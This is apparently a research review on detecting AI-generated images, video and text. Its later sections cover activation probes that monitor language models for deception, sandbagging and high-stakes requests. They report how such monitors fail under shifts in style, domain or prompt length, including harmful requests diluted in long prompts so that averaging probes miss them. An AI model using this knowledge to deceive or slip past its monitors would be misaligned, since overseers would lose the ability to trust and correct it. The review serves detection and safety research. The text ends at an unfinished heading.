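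Some detectors now handle such collections well. Guo and colleagues trained PE-SMP on images from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and report an average accuracy of 97.2% on seven benchmarks. It scored between 95.0% and 98.3% on the four benchmarks of images from online communities and social media, including Chameleon. The detector by Chen and colleagues, published the same month, reached 98.4% on GenImage but only 72.9% on Chameleon.

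Very recent generators are still harder to detect. Giakoumoglou and colleagues adapted DINOv3 into a detector called FOX, which had an average AUROC of 0.974 on 14 unseen generators and 0.907 on GPT-Image-2. On the same GPT-Image-2 test, B-Free scored 0.731 and SPAI, which looks for spectral irregularities, scored 0.637. FOX's results also depended on how the team chose among versions of the detector. On GenImage, the version that did best on data like its training set had an AUROC of 0.950, while the version that did best on Chameleon had 0.997. Invariant risk minimization's results on Colored MNIST had shown a similar dependence on how a version was chosen.

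In *REALIS*, a dataset from September 2026, AUROC averaged over detectors and generators was 0.859 on the main test images and about 0.75 on images from a separate set of generators called Expert. Both tests used the same photographs for comparison, so *REALIS* (2026) attributes the difference to the generated images alone. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) warns that a detector with a fixed operating point may look reliable on known generators yet pass many images from a newer one as human work.

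Qin and colleagues found that training existing detectors on more generators helped at first and then made them worse. As the generators become more diverse, their averages differ more, which adds to the variation among generated images. The real and generated images then overlap in a frozen CLIP encoder's feature space. When the team retrained several detectors on the same images from thousands of generators, UnivFD averaged 59.8% accuracy on four benchmarks and NPR averaged 55.4%. A general-purpose image network, trained in full on the same data, reached 89.7%. A trace that works across a few generators may therefore work poorly across thousands, and a frozen encoder may not separate real from generated images either.

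The hardest of these tests, *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), contains 600 generated or edited images collected from news reports, fact-checking sites and social media, along with 638 photographs of similar subjects. Many of the fakes had circulated as evidence for false claims, and some were real photographs with a small edit, so most of their pixels were genuine.

Ten specialized image detectors caught 27.6% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the photographs. Their average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to real and fake images, was 58.0%. B-Free and DDA did best, at 66.6% and 64.6%, but each still missed more than 60% of the fakes. A detector that Yu and colleagues built on a smaller Perception Encoder averaged 95.0% on eight other benchmarks but scored 60.6% here. PE-SMP was not among the ten, so its high scores elsewhere don't show how it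 would do on this test. All ten detectors also lost 7 to 45 points of AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100), so new thresholds alone could not make up the loss.

General-purpose models that accept images and text did better. They averaged 73.1% balanced accuracy, and the best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 79.2%. These models can use what a picture depicts as evidence. Kimi K3 correctly rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign in flames, based partly on the fact that the sign had survived the fire and partly on letters and flames that looked wrong. In such a case, subject matter is a good reason for the verdict if the model has information about the event.

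Some of the advantage came from information outside the picture. For 126 of the fakes, Yu and colleagues had both the original post or collage and a crop of the picture alone. Gemini detected 77.8% of these fakes when given the original files and 60.3% when given the crops, which often lacked a revealing caption or watermark.

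## Visible and behavioural flaws: do they outlast new generators?

Kimi K3 rejected the picture of the burning Hollywood sign partly because the letters and flames looked wrong. Flaws like these are meaningful in the everyday sense. Researchers have built detectors that look for unnatural mouth movements, missing pulses, impossible shadows and formulaic prose, hoping that generators will keep making such mistakes even after their pixel traces change. But once someone has described a flaw, developers can try to correct it.

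*Generalizable AI-generated Image Detection Based on Fractal Self-similarity in the Spectrum* (Xiao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that early detectors that looked for odd lighting or abnormal faces worked only on particular kinds of picture, so later research turned to low-level traces. The paper's own detector, which looks for a repeating pattern in the frequency spectrum, averaged 93.9% accuracy on 16 generators.

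### Reading lips

*Lips Don't Lie* (Haliassos, Vougioukas and colleagues, 2020) provides the best early evidence for detectors based on visible flaws. Most forged face videos change the mouth to fit another person's identity, speech or expression. The paper reports that fake mouths often failed to close fully on certain sounds, moved at uneven speeds, and had teeth that changed shape between frames.

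Researchers trained the LipForensics detector in two stages. First, a network learned to recognize spoken words from silent videos of real mouths, using more than 500,000 recorded utterances. One part of the network turns each frame into 512 numbers, and another part tracks those numbers over time. They then froze the first part and trained only the second to tell real clips from fake ones. Otherwise, the first part could have learned pixel traces of the forgery methods in the training set.

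The training data came from FaceForensics++, a collection of videos forged by four methods. In one test, the detectors were trained on three of the methods and tested on the fourth. In another, they were trained on all four and tested on four other datasets. A third test used videos corrupted in seven ways, including blur, noise and compression. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Detector | Unseen method | Other datasets | Corrupted video |
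|---|---|---|---|
| Xception (ordinary image network) | 0.779 | 0.753 | 0.783 |
| Patch-based (small local patterns) | 0.817 | 0.687 | 0.675 |
| Face X-ray (the edge where a new face meets the old picture) | 0.949 | 0.812 | 0.775 |
| LipForensics without lip-reading training | 0.867 | 0.744 | – |
| LipForensics | 0.971 | 0.877 | 0.925 |

On lightly compressed videos forged by methods from the training set, LipForensics scored 0.997 and Xception 0.993. LipForensics therefore had the smaller shift gap and the higher score on new data. Compression reduced Face X-ray's average score to 0.552, but LipForensics's only to 0.956. LipForensics did worst of all the detectors when blocks covered parts of the picture, which is consistent with it relying on the visible shape and movement of the mouth.

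The fourth row of the table shows that looking only at the mouth doesn't explain the result. Pretraining on lip reading also helped more than other kinds of pretraining. On two of the new datasets, networks pretrained to recognize human actions or faces reached at most 73.9% and 76.4% accuracy, respectively. A network pretrained on lip reading reached 83.2% and 84.6% even without the freeze, although the same architecture was no better than the others when trained from scratch.

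But nobody gave LipForensics a list of flaws to look for, and its 512 features are unlabelled. The first training stage used only real videos, so traces of forgery could not help the network at that point. Jabbour and colleagues' heart-failure classifier improved for a similar reason.

Haliassos and colleagues note that LipForensics can't examine still images and would probably miss a forgery that hides the mouth or leaves it unaltered. Their test videos all date from 2020 or earlier, so we can't tell from these scores how well the method works on current fakes.

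### The missing pulse

Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin of the face. Blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it, so the skin changes colour very slightly. A program can estimate the pulse from an ordinary video by averaging the colour of the face in each frame and looking for a rhythm of about 42 to 180 beats per minute. *Improved Optical Flow Estimation Method for Deepfake Videos* describes an early detector based on the assumption that fake faces would have a disrupted heartbeat rhythm or none. This assumption was reasonable because most face-swapping tools did not model a pulse.

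Seibold and colleagues (2025) found in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* that it no longer holds. They filmed twelve people and used sensors to record the heartbeats of some of them. They then made 858 face swaps with one method and 32 with DeepFaceLive, which swaps faces in real time. A face swap starts from a "driver" video of a real person and keeps that person's movements and expressions.

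In the genuine videos, the heart rate estimated from skin colour differed from the sensor's reading by 1.80 beats per minute on average. In the two sets of fakes, it differed from the driver's reading by 1.85 and 3.24. The estimates for the fakes also rose and fell with the driver's heart rate, with median correlations of 0.55 and 0.89. The fakes evidently carried the driver's pulse, though the signal was weaker than in the originals.

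The team found plausible heart rates in most of the older fakes they examined from KoDF, a collection published in 2021, but had no sensor readings to check them against. Some earlier fakes may therefore have had a pulse too, and poor video quality may have hidden it.

It is also doubtful that earlier "pulse detectors" relied on the pulse. Seibold and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which colour changes at 4.68 to 15 cycles per second (about 280 to 900 beats per minute) separated real videos from fakes better than those at human heart rates. A classifier said to detect the pulse may therefore have been using video noise.

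Abnormal blinking is a simpler example of a meaningful flaw specific to one generation of tools. Early deepfake programs learned from photographs of people with their eyes open, so the faces they produced blinked abnormally, and a 2018 detector looked for this. A person who never blinks is a good reason to suspect a video, but developers could fix the flaw by adding pictures of closed eyes to the training data.

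Seibold and colleagues now suggest checking how blood flow varies across the face. A preliminary classifier based on this had an AUROC of 0.874 on a subset of their videos. They expect that forgers may try to imitate these patterns too. Their results don't show whether a video generated entirely from a written description has a pulse, since such a video has no driver to inherit one from.

### Shadows and vanishing points

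Perspective is a stricter test, because it follows from the geometry of a camera. An ideal camera with focal length f maps a point (X, Y, Z) in the scene to (fX/Z, fY/Z) in the picture. Suppose a straight line starts at (X₀, Y₀, Z₀) and runs in the direction (a, b, c), with c not equal to zero. After a distance t along the line, its image is at

( f(X₀ + ta)/(Z₀ + tc), f(Y₀ + tb)/(Z₀ + tc) )

As t grows, this approaches (fa/c, fb/c), which doesn't depend on the starting point. Parallel lines, such as the edges of a straight corridor, therefore share a vanishing point. This holds in real photographs, apart from lens distortion, but may not hold in generated ones.

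Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, trained three classifiers on geometric features instead of pixels. The first used the outlines of objects and their shadows, the second used the straight lines in the image, and the third used an estimate of how each point lies relative to the horizon and vanishing points. All three were trained on real photographs and images from one generator, Kandinsky, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.97.

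The team tested the line classifier on indoor images selected because a classifier trained on pixels did no better than chance on them. The line classifier had an AUROC of 0.82 on these images. This shows that geometry can supply evidence the pixel classifier missed, but not that geometry is better in general, since the images were chosen for the pixel classifier's failures and its AUROC on ordinary indoor images was 0.99.

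A geometric classifier could also learn a shortcut. The outdoor photographs came from collections of street scenes, so the classifier might have distinguished them from generated images by their usual camera position. The team's results on 1,000 newer photographs from social media and other sources make this less likely to be the whole explanation.

The classifiers also worked on images from Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly, but not on those from DeepFloyd. Classifiers trained on DeepFloyd images could detect that generator but did less well on the others. Different generators may therefore break the same geometric rules in different ways, and a classifier may learn only the kinds of error it has seen.

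Sarkar and colleagues speculated that fixing these errors would require changing the structure of generators, not just adding training data. Their experiments used generators from around 2023, so we can't tell from them whether later generators still make the same errors.

### Asking a model whether the picture makes sense

A vision-language model, which takes images and text, can look for many kinds of flaw without training on examples from a particular generator. In *Generalizable Detection of AI Generated Images*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested five open models from the Qwen series against ten specialized detectors. They tried 168 prompts on a small set of images and kept the best prompt for each model. The table gives percentage accuracy for some of the detectors. WildRF contains images collected in the wild, and Chameleon contains the realistic fakes described earlier.

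| Detector | WildRF | Chameleon | GenImage | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 67.5 | 59.3 | 93.7 | 75.4 |
| D³ | 63.3 | 65.9 | 97.1 | 81.2 |
| DDA | 84.7 | 84.8 | 88.5 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.8 | 81.4 | 75.5 | 81.0 |
| Three specialized detectors and three Qwen models combined | 93.9 | 82.1 | 97.1 | 90.0 |

Qwen did much better than most specialized detectors on WildRF and Chameleon, and worse than many on GenImage. The combination had the highest average, which suggests that the two kinds of detector make different mistakes. But DDA, which relies on carefully matched training data, had a higher average than Qwen and varied less between benchmarks, so judging plausibility wasn't the best way to get steady results.

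We also cannot attribute all of Qwen's success to plausibility, because some prompts asked about logical consistency while others told the models to inspect pixel-level artifacts.

### Readers who recognize AI prose

People can be very good at detecting AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, collected 150 English nonfiction articles from American publications and had language models write another 150 with the same titles and subtitles. Readers saw them in five batches of 60. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o followed by paraphrasing, o1-Pro, and o1-Pro with instructions to avoid known signs of AI writing.

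On the first batch, four people with little experience of using language models for writing caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Five people who often used the models for writing caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged about 4%. Over all five batches, the experienced readers' majority vote was wrong about one of 300 articles. The team recruited four of these five to match the background of the other, who had done exceptionally well, so they weren't a random sample of such users.

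The experienced readers also explained their verdicts, and mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of the explanations, including words such as "crucial" and "testament". They mentioned sentence structure in 35.9%, grammar and punctuation in 24.8%, originality in 23.7%, and quotations in 22.3%, often because all the quoted speakers sounded alike.

Individual readers were much less reliable than the vote. One caught 93.3% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles, 16.7% of the ordinary o1-Pro articles and none of the disguised ones. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-Pro used both. Another relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch. The vote stayed accurate because the readers looked for different things, and no change of generator removed all their cues.

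One version of Pangram, a commercial automatic detector, caught 99.3% of the AI articles, as many as the vote did, but wrongly flagged 2.7% of the human ones. Binoculars, a detector that uses how predictable the text is, caught only 6.7% of the disguised articles.

### Do newer models still give themselves away?

Evidence on current models comes mostly from software. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models a single text and asked them to list the main clues before deciding who wrote it. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o judged the prose with 55% accuracy, GPT-5.2 with 75% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 94%. On a larger collection, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each detected 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 human texts, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

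The models gave reasons a person could accept, such as hedged claims and openly stated morals. Their performance also held up on newer texts. On 200 stories from after the detectors' training cutoffs, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. On 1,000 news articles published after all the models' releases, the models' labels matched Pangram's 93 to 98% of the time, though both could be wrong about the same articles.

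A model's stated reason may have little influence on its verdict. In 9.5% of its explanations for human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a date showed the text was older than language models. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of Claude's verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt.

Trained detectors do have weak spots. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, but caught only 70.8% of AI texts in languages other than English. In *SnapJudge* (2026), Pangram 4 caught only 32.4% of AI-written mathematical proofs when given text extracted from PDF files.

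A story's narrative may be a more lasting cue of AI authorship than its style. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) compared human stories with stories by five language models. Another model answered fixed questions about each story, such as how openly it states its moral and how often it jumps in time. A classifier using only the narrative answers had an F1 score of 93.2, compared with 85.8 for one using only the style answers. The narrative classifier still scored 93.9 on stories edited to change their style.

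The team argues that these features may last because changing them means rewriting the story. But the training and test stories came from the same five models, so the experiment didn't include a new generator. On the original stories, an ordinary text classifier scored 99.9, well above the classifier that used named narrative features.

### Who would remove the flaw?

How long a flaw lasts depends partly on whether anyone benefits from removing it. Developers of video generators have a reason to fix mouth movements that viewers notice. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* that clichés can also be removed, by training ChatGPT further on an individual author's complete works. The AI-text detector Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts produced by ordinary prompting, but only 3% of those from the retrained models. The median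 cost was $81 per author.

AI companies' incentive to change their models' prose depends on who reads it. Readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred human excerpts to ordinary AI ones, but began to prefer the AI excerpts after the models received extra training. College-educated general readers already preferred the quality of the ordinary AI prose. A company that mainly serves general readers may have little reason to change that prose, which could help explain why detectors still recognize so much AI writing.

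Geometric errors might last because a picture can look convincing even if its vanishing points are slightly wrong, so users may not demand a correction. But generators learn from photographs that obey the rules of perspective, so imitating those photographs better could reduce the errors without anyone setting out to fix them. Similarly, the face swaps that Seibold and colleagues studied acquired a pulse from their driver videos, although the tools were not designed to reproduce one. A cue can therefore disappear even when nobody has an incentive to remove it. Local blood flow might last longer as a cue, but a generator that copied real faces closely enough would reproduce that too.

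Conflict with known facts is more likely to last as a cue. If a picture supports a false claim, such as that the Hollywood sign was destroyed, a better generator can't make the claim true, though the monitor still has to know the facts. But such a conflict is weak evidence that a picture was generated, since a genuine photograph with a false caption can also contradict the facts, and a generated picture of an ordinary kitchen may not.

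## Linear probes: which concept has the probe learned?

A language model can lie without leaving a detectable flaw in its output, so researchers have looked for signs of deception in its activations, usually with linear probes. A probe's training labels have clear meanings, such as "honest" and "deceptive", but nobody chooses the features it uses. The direction that separates the two sets of examples may represent deception or anything else that differs between them.

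### Training on contrasts

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a common method called the instruction pair. Researchers present a simple factual statement as the model's answer under two different system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation). One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, the other a deceptive one. They record the activations at one layer as the model processes the answer, then use logistic regression to find the weights that best predict which instruction the model had. The team leaves out the last five tokens of the answer so that the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true. For example, at "The blue whale is the", the model hasn't yet reached "largest" or "smallest", the word that makes the statement true or false.

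Both answers contain the same words, so the probe can't separate them by topic, length or style. But the instructions differ, and the probe may learn to detect when the model is playing a dishonest character, which is not the same as deceiving someone. Researchers can instead collect honest and deceptive answers from realistic scenarios, but those answers may differ in topic, length or style as well as in honesty.

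### Two strong results

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues) trained probes on the open language model Llama-3.3-70B. One training set used instruction pairs and another used simple roleplaying scenarios. The tests included a trading assistant that concealed insider trading and a model that deliberately did badly on safety tests (sandbagging). AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive answers.

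That 1% comes from chats unrelated to deception, so we can't infer from it how often the probe would flag an honest answer in a conversation about fraud. The team reports that the probe sometimes reacted to the topic of deception rather than to an intention to deceive, and considers the probe's performance too weak for a robust defence.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used the same language model and took care to remove confounds. Their probe is trained to detect text suggesting that a conversation could lead to significant harm. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, set in the same field and involving the same kinds of people. It then wrote a message for each situation. The messages varied in language, length, tone and style, but the team instructed GPT-4o to make the two in each pair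 as similar as possible. The team also removed examples dominated by telltale words such as "minor" or "trivial".

The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, had a mean AUROC of 0.916 on six datasets from other sources, including medical reports and social media posts about mental health. Using a plain average over tokens instead worked nearly as well. A classifier based on word frequencies did far worse on the new data, so the probe had learned more than a list of alarming words.

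A single word could still cause a false positive. The probe flagged a question about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the team removed the word "emergency". The probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using the probe as a low-compute first filter and sending uncertain cases to a monitor that uses more compute.

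### The same deception datasets, different results

An independent replication in 2026 used three datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging) with five models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. On new examples from the training dataset, the probes' mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. In 30 tests on a different dataset, the mean was 0.468. All five probes trained on roleplaying usually scored honest answers in the sandbagging dataset as more deceptive than sandbagged ones, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. But the small models only processed answers written by the 70-billion-parameter model, so the experiment tested whether their activations reflect deception in another model's text.

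The result also depends on the probe's details. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used the same roleplaying data with Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five models in the replication, but read a different layer. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.157 in the replication. On two insider-trading tests it scored 0.706 and 0.874.

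Yoo and Skapars also checked whether the activations contained the information the probe had missed. They kept only the 100 principal components of the roleplaying activations, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. A probe trained on sandbagging examples in this smaller space reached 0.869. When they used labelled sandbagging examples to select about 14 of the components, but still trained the probe's weights on roleplaying data, it reached 0.832. The probe could therefore have learned a much better direction from the roleplaying data, but only with some guide to which components to keep.

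In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that a more flexible classifier would not find that direction by itself. They collected lies that language models told in 12 settings, such as denying an ability or agreeing with a user's mistake. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether a transcript contained a lie, instead of training a linear probe. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely better than asking the original model.

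Detectors trained on one kind of feigned inability worked well on deliberate mistakes at chess, which also involve a claim of inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to roleplay. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie. They cite similar failures across types of lie in Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of honest and deceptive answers from six scenarios. The problem seems worse for deception than for some other targets. Kirch and colleagues (2025) tested probes for eight behaviours in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, and deception probes lost the most AUROC when the data came from a new domain.

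Changing only the subject matter can make a test of distribution shift too easy. *Rift* (2026) reports that probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) had an AUROC of 1.0 on lies about the other two. Each subject had only 12 facts, and the lies shared a template. The paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned this surface structure instead of deception.

### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

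A probe with an AUROC of 0.157 is in one sense more informative than a probe that scores examples at random, because multiplying every score by −1 reverses the ranking and gives an AUROC of 1 − 0.157 = 0.843. The probe's direction is still related to the label in the new data, but with the opposite sign.

A simplified model shows how this can happen. Let y be +1 for a deceptive answer and −1 for an honest one, and let s be +1 or −1 for two styles of writing. Suppose that all four values are equally common overall within their pairs and that the activations are

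x = y·u + s·v + noise

where u and v are perpendicular directions for deception and style. If the correlation between y and s is ρ in the training data, the difference between the average deceptive and the average honest activation is

w = 2u + 2ρv

This difference is itself a simple linear probe. On new data, where the correlation is ρ′, the average score of deceptive answers exceeds that of honest ones by

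w·(2u + 2ρ′v) = 4(‖u‖² + ρρ′‖v‖²)

Suppose u has length 1, v has length 2 and ρ is 0.9. The difference in scores is then about 17 on the training data, 4 if style is no longer correlated with deception, and −3.2 if ρ′ is −0.5. In the last case the probe tends to rank honest answers above deceptive ones, even though part of its direction represents deception. Logistic regression would choose somewhat different weights, but it can combine the two directions for the same reason.

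A developer can't fix this by routinely reversing the scores, because only labelled examples from the new domain show which sign is right. The reversed probe would also fail on the original data. A high AUROC after the reversal would not prove that the probe detects deception, since style alone might explain it.

Averages over many tests can hide reversals. In the replication on smaller models, 11 of the 30 AUROCs were below 0.5, so the mean of 0.468 combines reversed probes with probes that worked to some degree.

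*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) includes a dataset in which the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects false statements, so the team labeled true statements as lies. A probe trained on these examples did worse than chance on ordinary true and false statements, with an AUROC of about 0.28. It had presumably learned, in part, to score true statements as lies.

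### When the average hides an attack

A probe can also fail after a shift even though its direction is right. If a harmful request takes up k of a prompt's n tokens, its tokens have an average score of a, and the others have an average score of b, then a probe that averages over all tokens gives the prompt a score of

b + (k/n)(a − b)

A request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 therefore moves the score by only 1/9,000 of the difference between a and b.

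Kramár and colleagues tested this by hiding requests for help with cyberattacks among long passages of computer code. The table gives some of their results in percent. Every probe except the one in the fourth row trained only on shorter prompts.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
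| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 75.4 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| Attention within short windows, highest window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 11.5 |

The two linear probes learn their weights in the same way and differ only in how they combine token scores. Changing that step reduced the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%, so the probe's direction must have responded to the attacks. But taking the highest score also raises the risk of false alarms, because a single high-scoring token can flag a harmless conversation. The probe in the last row limits this risk by averaging scores over windows of ten tokens before taking the maximum.

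Training on long prompts worked about as well as the new design, but cost 22 times as much. The team also tried passing uncertain cases to a language model. When the probe passed on about 8% of cases, the combined monitor had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. No probe did best on every kind of shift, and Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization needs both a suitable design and varied training data.

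### Is deception one direction?

The failures on new types of lie suggest that "deception" may not correspond to a single feature of the activations. Ying and colleagues studied this in Llama-3.3-70B with true and false claims about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these types did well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user.

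A probe trained on all the domains did well on each one. A general direction therefore exists, even though training on single domains didn't find it. But the joint probe's training data included every kind of lie in the test, so this result doesn't show that the probe would detect a new kind.

The team also found directions that work in only one domain. They removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what remained. These probes were still accurate in the domain they were trained on, but their accuracy fell towards chance in others. An ordinary probe may therefore combine general and specific directions, and its training data affect how much of each it uses.

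The general direction, though the most stable across domains, may also play little part in the model's behaviour. When the team added domain-specific directions to the model's activations, they increased its confidence in correct answers relative to wrong ones. Adding the general direction slightly reduced performance.

Ying and colleagues could predict how well a probe would transfer from a measure of similarity between two probes:

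cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a is the direction learned in the training domain, b is the direction learned in the test domain, and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. The measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes this result less surprising. The probe trained on the test domain is almost perfect there, so another probe whose scores follow it closely will also do well. Developers can't use the measure to predict a failure in a domain without labels, because they need labels to find b.

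Instructed deception also differs from spontaneous deception, in which the prompt gives the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B. Their directions overlapped only partly, with a cosine of 0.52 for invented facts and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance.

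A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. When trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous deception, the best result was 0.918. When the classifier also had to name the type of deception, it identified only 16% of the spontaneous inventions after training on instructed examples. This is inconvenient for developers because instructed deception is much easier to produce and label. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also works on the obvious cases. The spontaneous examples also had noisier labels, which may have kept the probe from relying on features specific to one setting.

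*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) rejects the idea that a single direction represents deception in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. One-dimensional probes reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal from many weak features. To test whether the probes were just measuring the model's uncertainty about its next word, the paper removed that information, which changed AUROC by at most 0.004.

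### A separate probe for each kind of deception

If deception is several concepts, developers could train a probe for each one they care about. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and hoaxes, along with many other pairs. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, factual statements, layer and selection of tokens. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%.

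Across ten deception datasets, the mean AUROC was 0.689 with the standard pair and 0.721 with the pair that did best on a few validation examples. It was 0.797 when the team picked the best targeted probe for each dataset after seeing the results, but this figure is too high because the highest of many scores partly reflects luck. When the team chose a probe using half of a dataset, that probe came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only eight. Naming the kind of deception in advance therefore helps, though probably by less than the gain from 0.689 to 0.797 suggests.

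Natarajan and colleagues take the importance of the instructions as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of an answer. But the training labels also come from the instructions, so their wording would matter just as much if the probes detected the instruction itself.

One of the team's examples fits this less favourable reading. Under its system prompt, the model had to speak for Boeing and protect the company's reputation, even if this meant leaving out information. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer about faulty software as deceptive. That answer went against the model's assigned role, which may be what the probe detected. A probe trained on instructions about outright lies classified the answer correctly.

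On the dataset this example comes from, which pressures the model to contradict facts it has learned, the standard probe's AUROC was 0.374, compared with 0.697 for the probe for dishonesty under pressure.

### What varied training data can fix

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* gives the clearest evidence that better training data can help. Its probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean examples but failed when the writing style changed. Adding varied styles to the training data raised the mean AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles not in that data. McKenzie and colleagues also found a clear improvement after adding just 32 labelled examples from the data their probe would be used on.

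Hopkins and colleagues, by contrast, found that combining several datasets did not help their detectors with new types of lie. The simplified model above suggests a reason for the difference. Varying the style brings ρ close to zero, which removes v from the probe's direction, but that doesn't help if a new type of lie has a different u.

The size of the monitored model might also matter. The strongest deception-detection results come from a model with 70 billion parameters, and many of the failures come from much smaller ones. But *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* attributes an apparent effect of size to narrow training data, and Ying and colleagues' probes missed sycophantic lies in a 70-billion-parameter model.

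### Is the answer already in the text?

A property is probably easier to detect when it is evident from the text. McKenzie and colleagues define high stakes by what the text indicates, whereas whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model believes, which the text may not reveal. GPT-4o labelled the training and test data for the high-stakes probe by reading the text, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes, although people who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4o's labels about 87% of the time.

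In many deception datasets, the text itself contains clues to which answers are deceptive. In the replication on smaller models, a probe on even the 1-billion-parameter model could almost perfectly separate honest from sandbagging answers written by another model, as long as it had been trained on that dataset. In the experiments by Hopkins and colleagues, Qwen3-235B recognized lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked about them. A high score on such data therefore doesn't show that a probe has found anything a careful reader would miss.

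A probe would be most useful for lies that leave no clue in the text, but these are also the hardest to label. Hopkins and colleagues asked each model a question in a neutral setting and again under pressure, then looked for contradictions. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases, about 25% of the labels changed. Some contradictions may have been random variation, and a model playing a spokesperson may not represent its answer as a lie. A detector trained on such labels could learn to recognize the pressure or the role, and it would still score well on a test labeled the same way.

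## Sparse-autoencoder features against ordinary probes

A linear probe for deception may also respond to style, topic or the role in the prompt, and nobody can tell from its weights how much each contributes. Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a remedy, because if a probe uses 16 described latents instead of thousands of activation dimensions, a person can see what it relies on, and it has fewer ways to fit accidental patterns in the training data. Several teams have tested this by training both kinds of probe on activations from the same model.

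### Why researchers expected latents to transfer

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had expected a probe on a few latents to favour the true signal. They assumed that harmful intent in a user's prompt was a fairly simple combination of basic concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, and phrasing typical of people trying to misuse a model. A good SAE would give each of these its own latent or small group of latents, and a sparse probe could then pick out the relevant ones.

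Other evidence suggested that latents can be quite abstract. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and describe the resulting features as multilingual and able to generalize to images. A monitor built on such features should work nearly as well when the language or format changes.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because a sparse probe has few weights but can choose from a huge number of latents, often about 131,000 in these experiments. The usual procedure picks the latents that best separate the training examples, whether they represent the target or an artifact.

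### A comparison on 113 datasets

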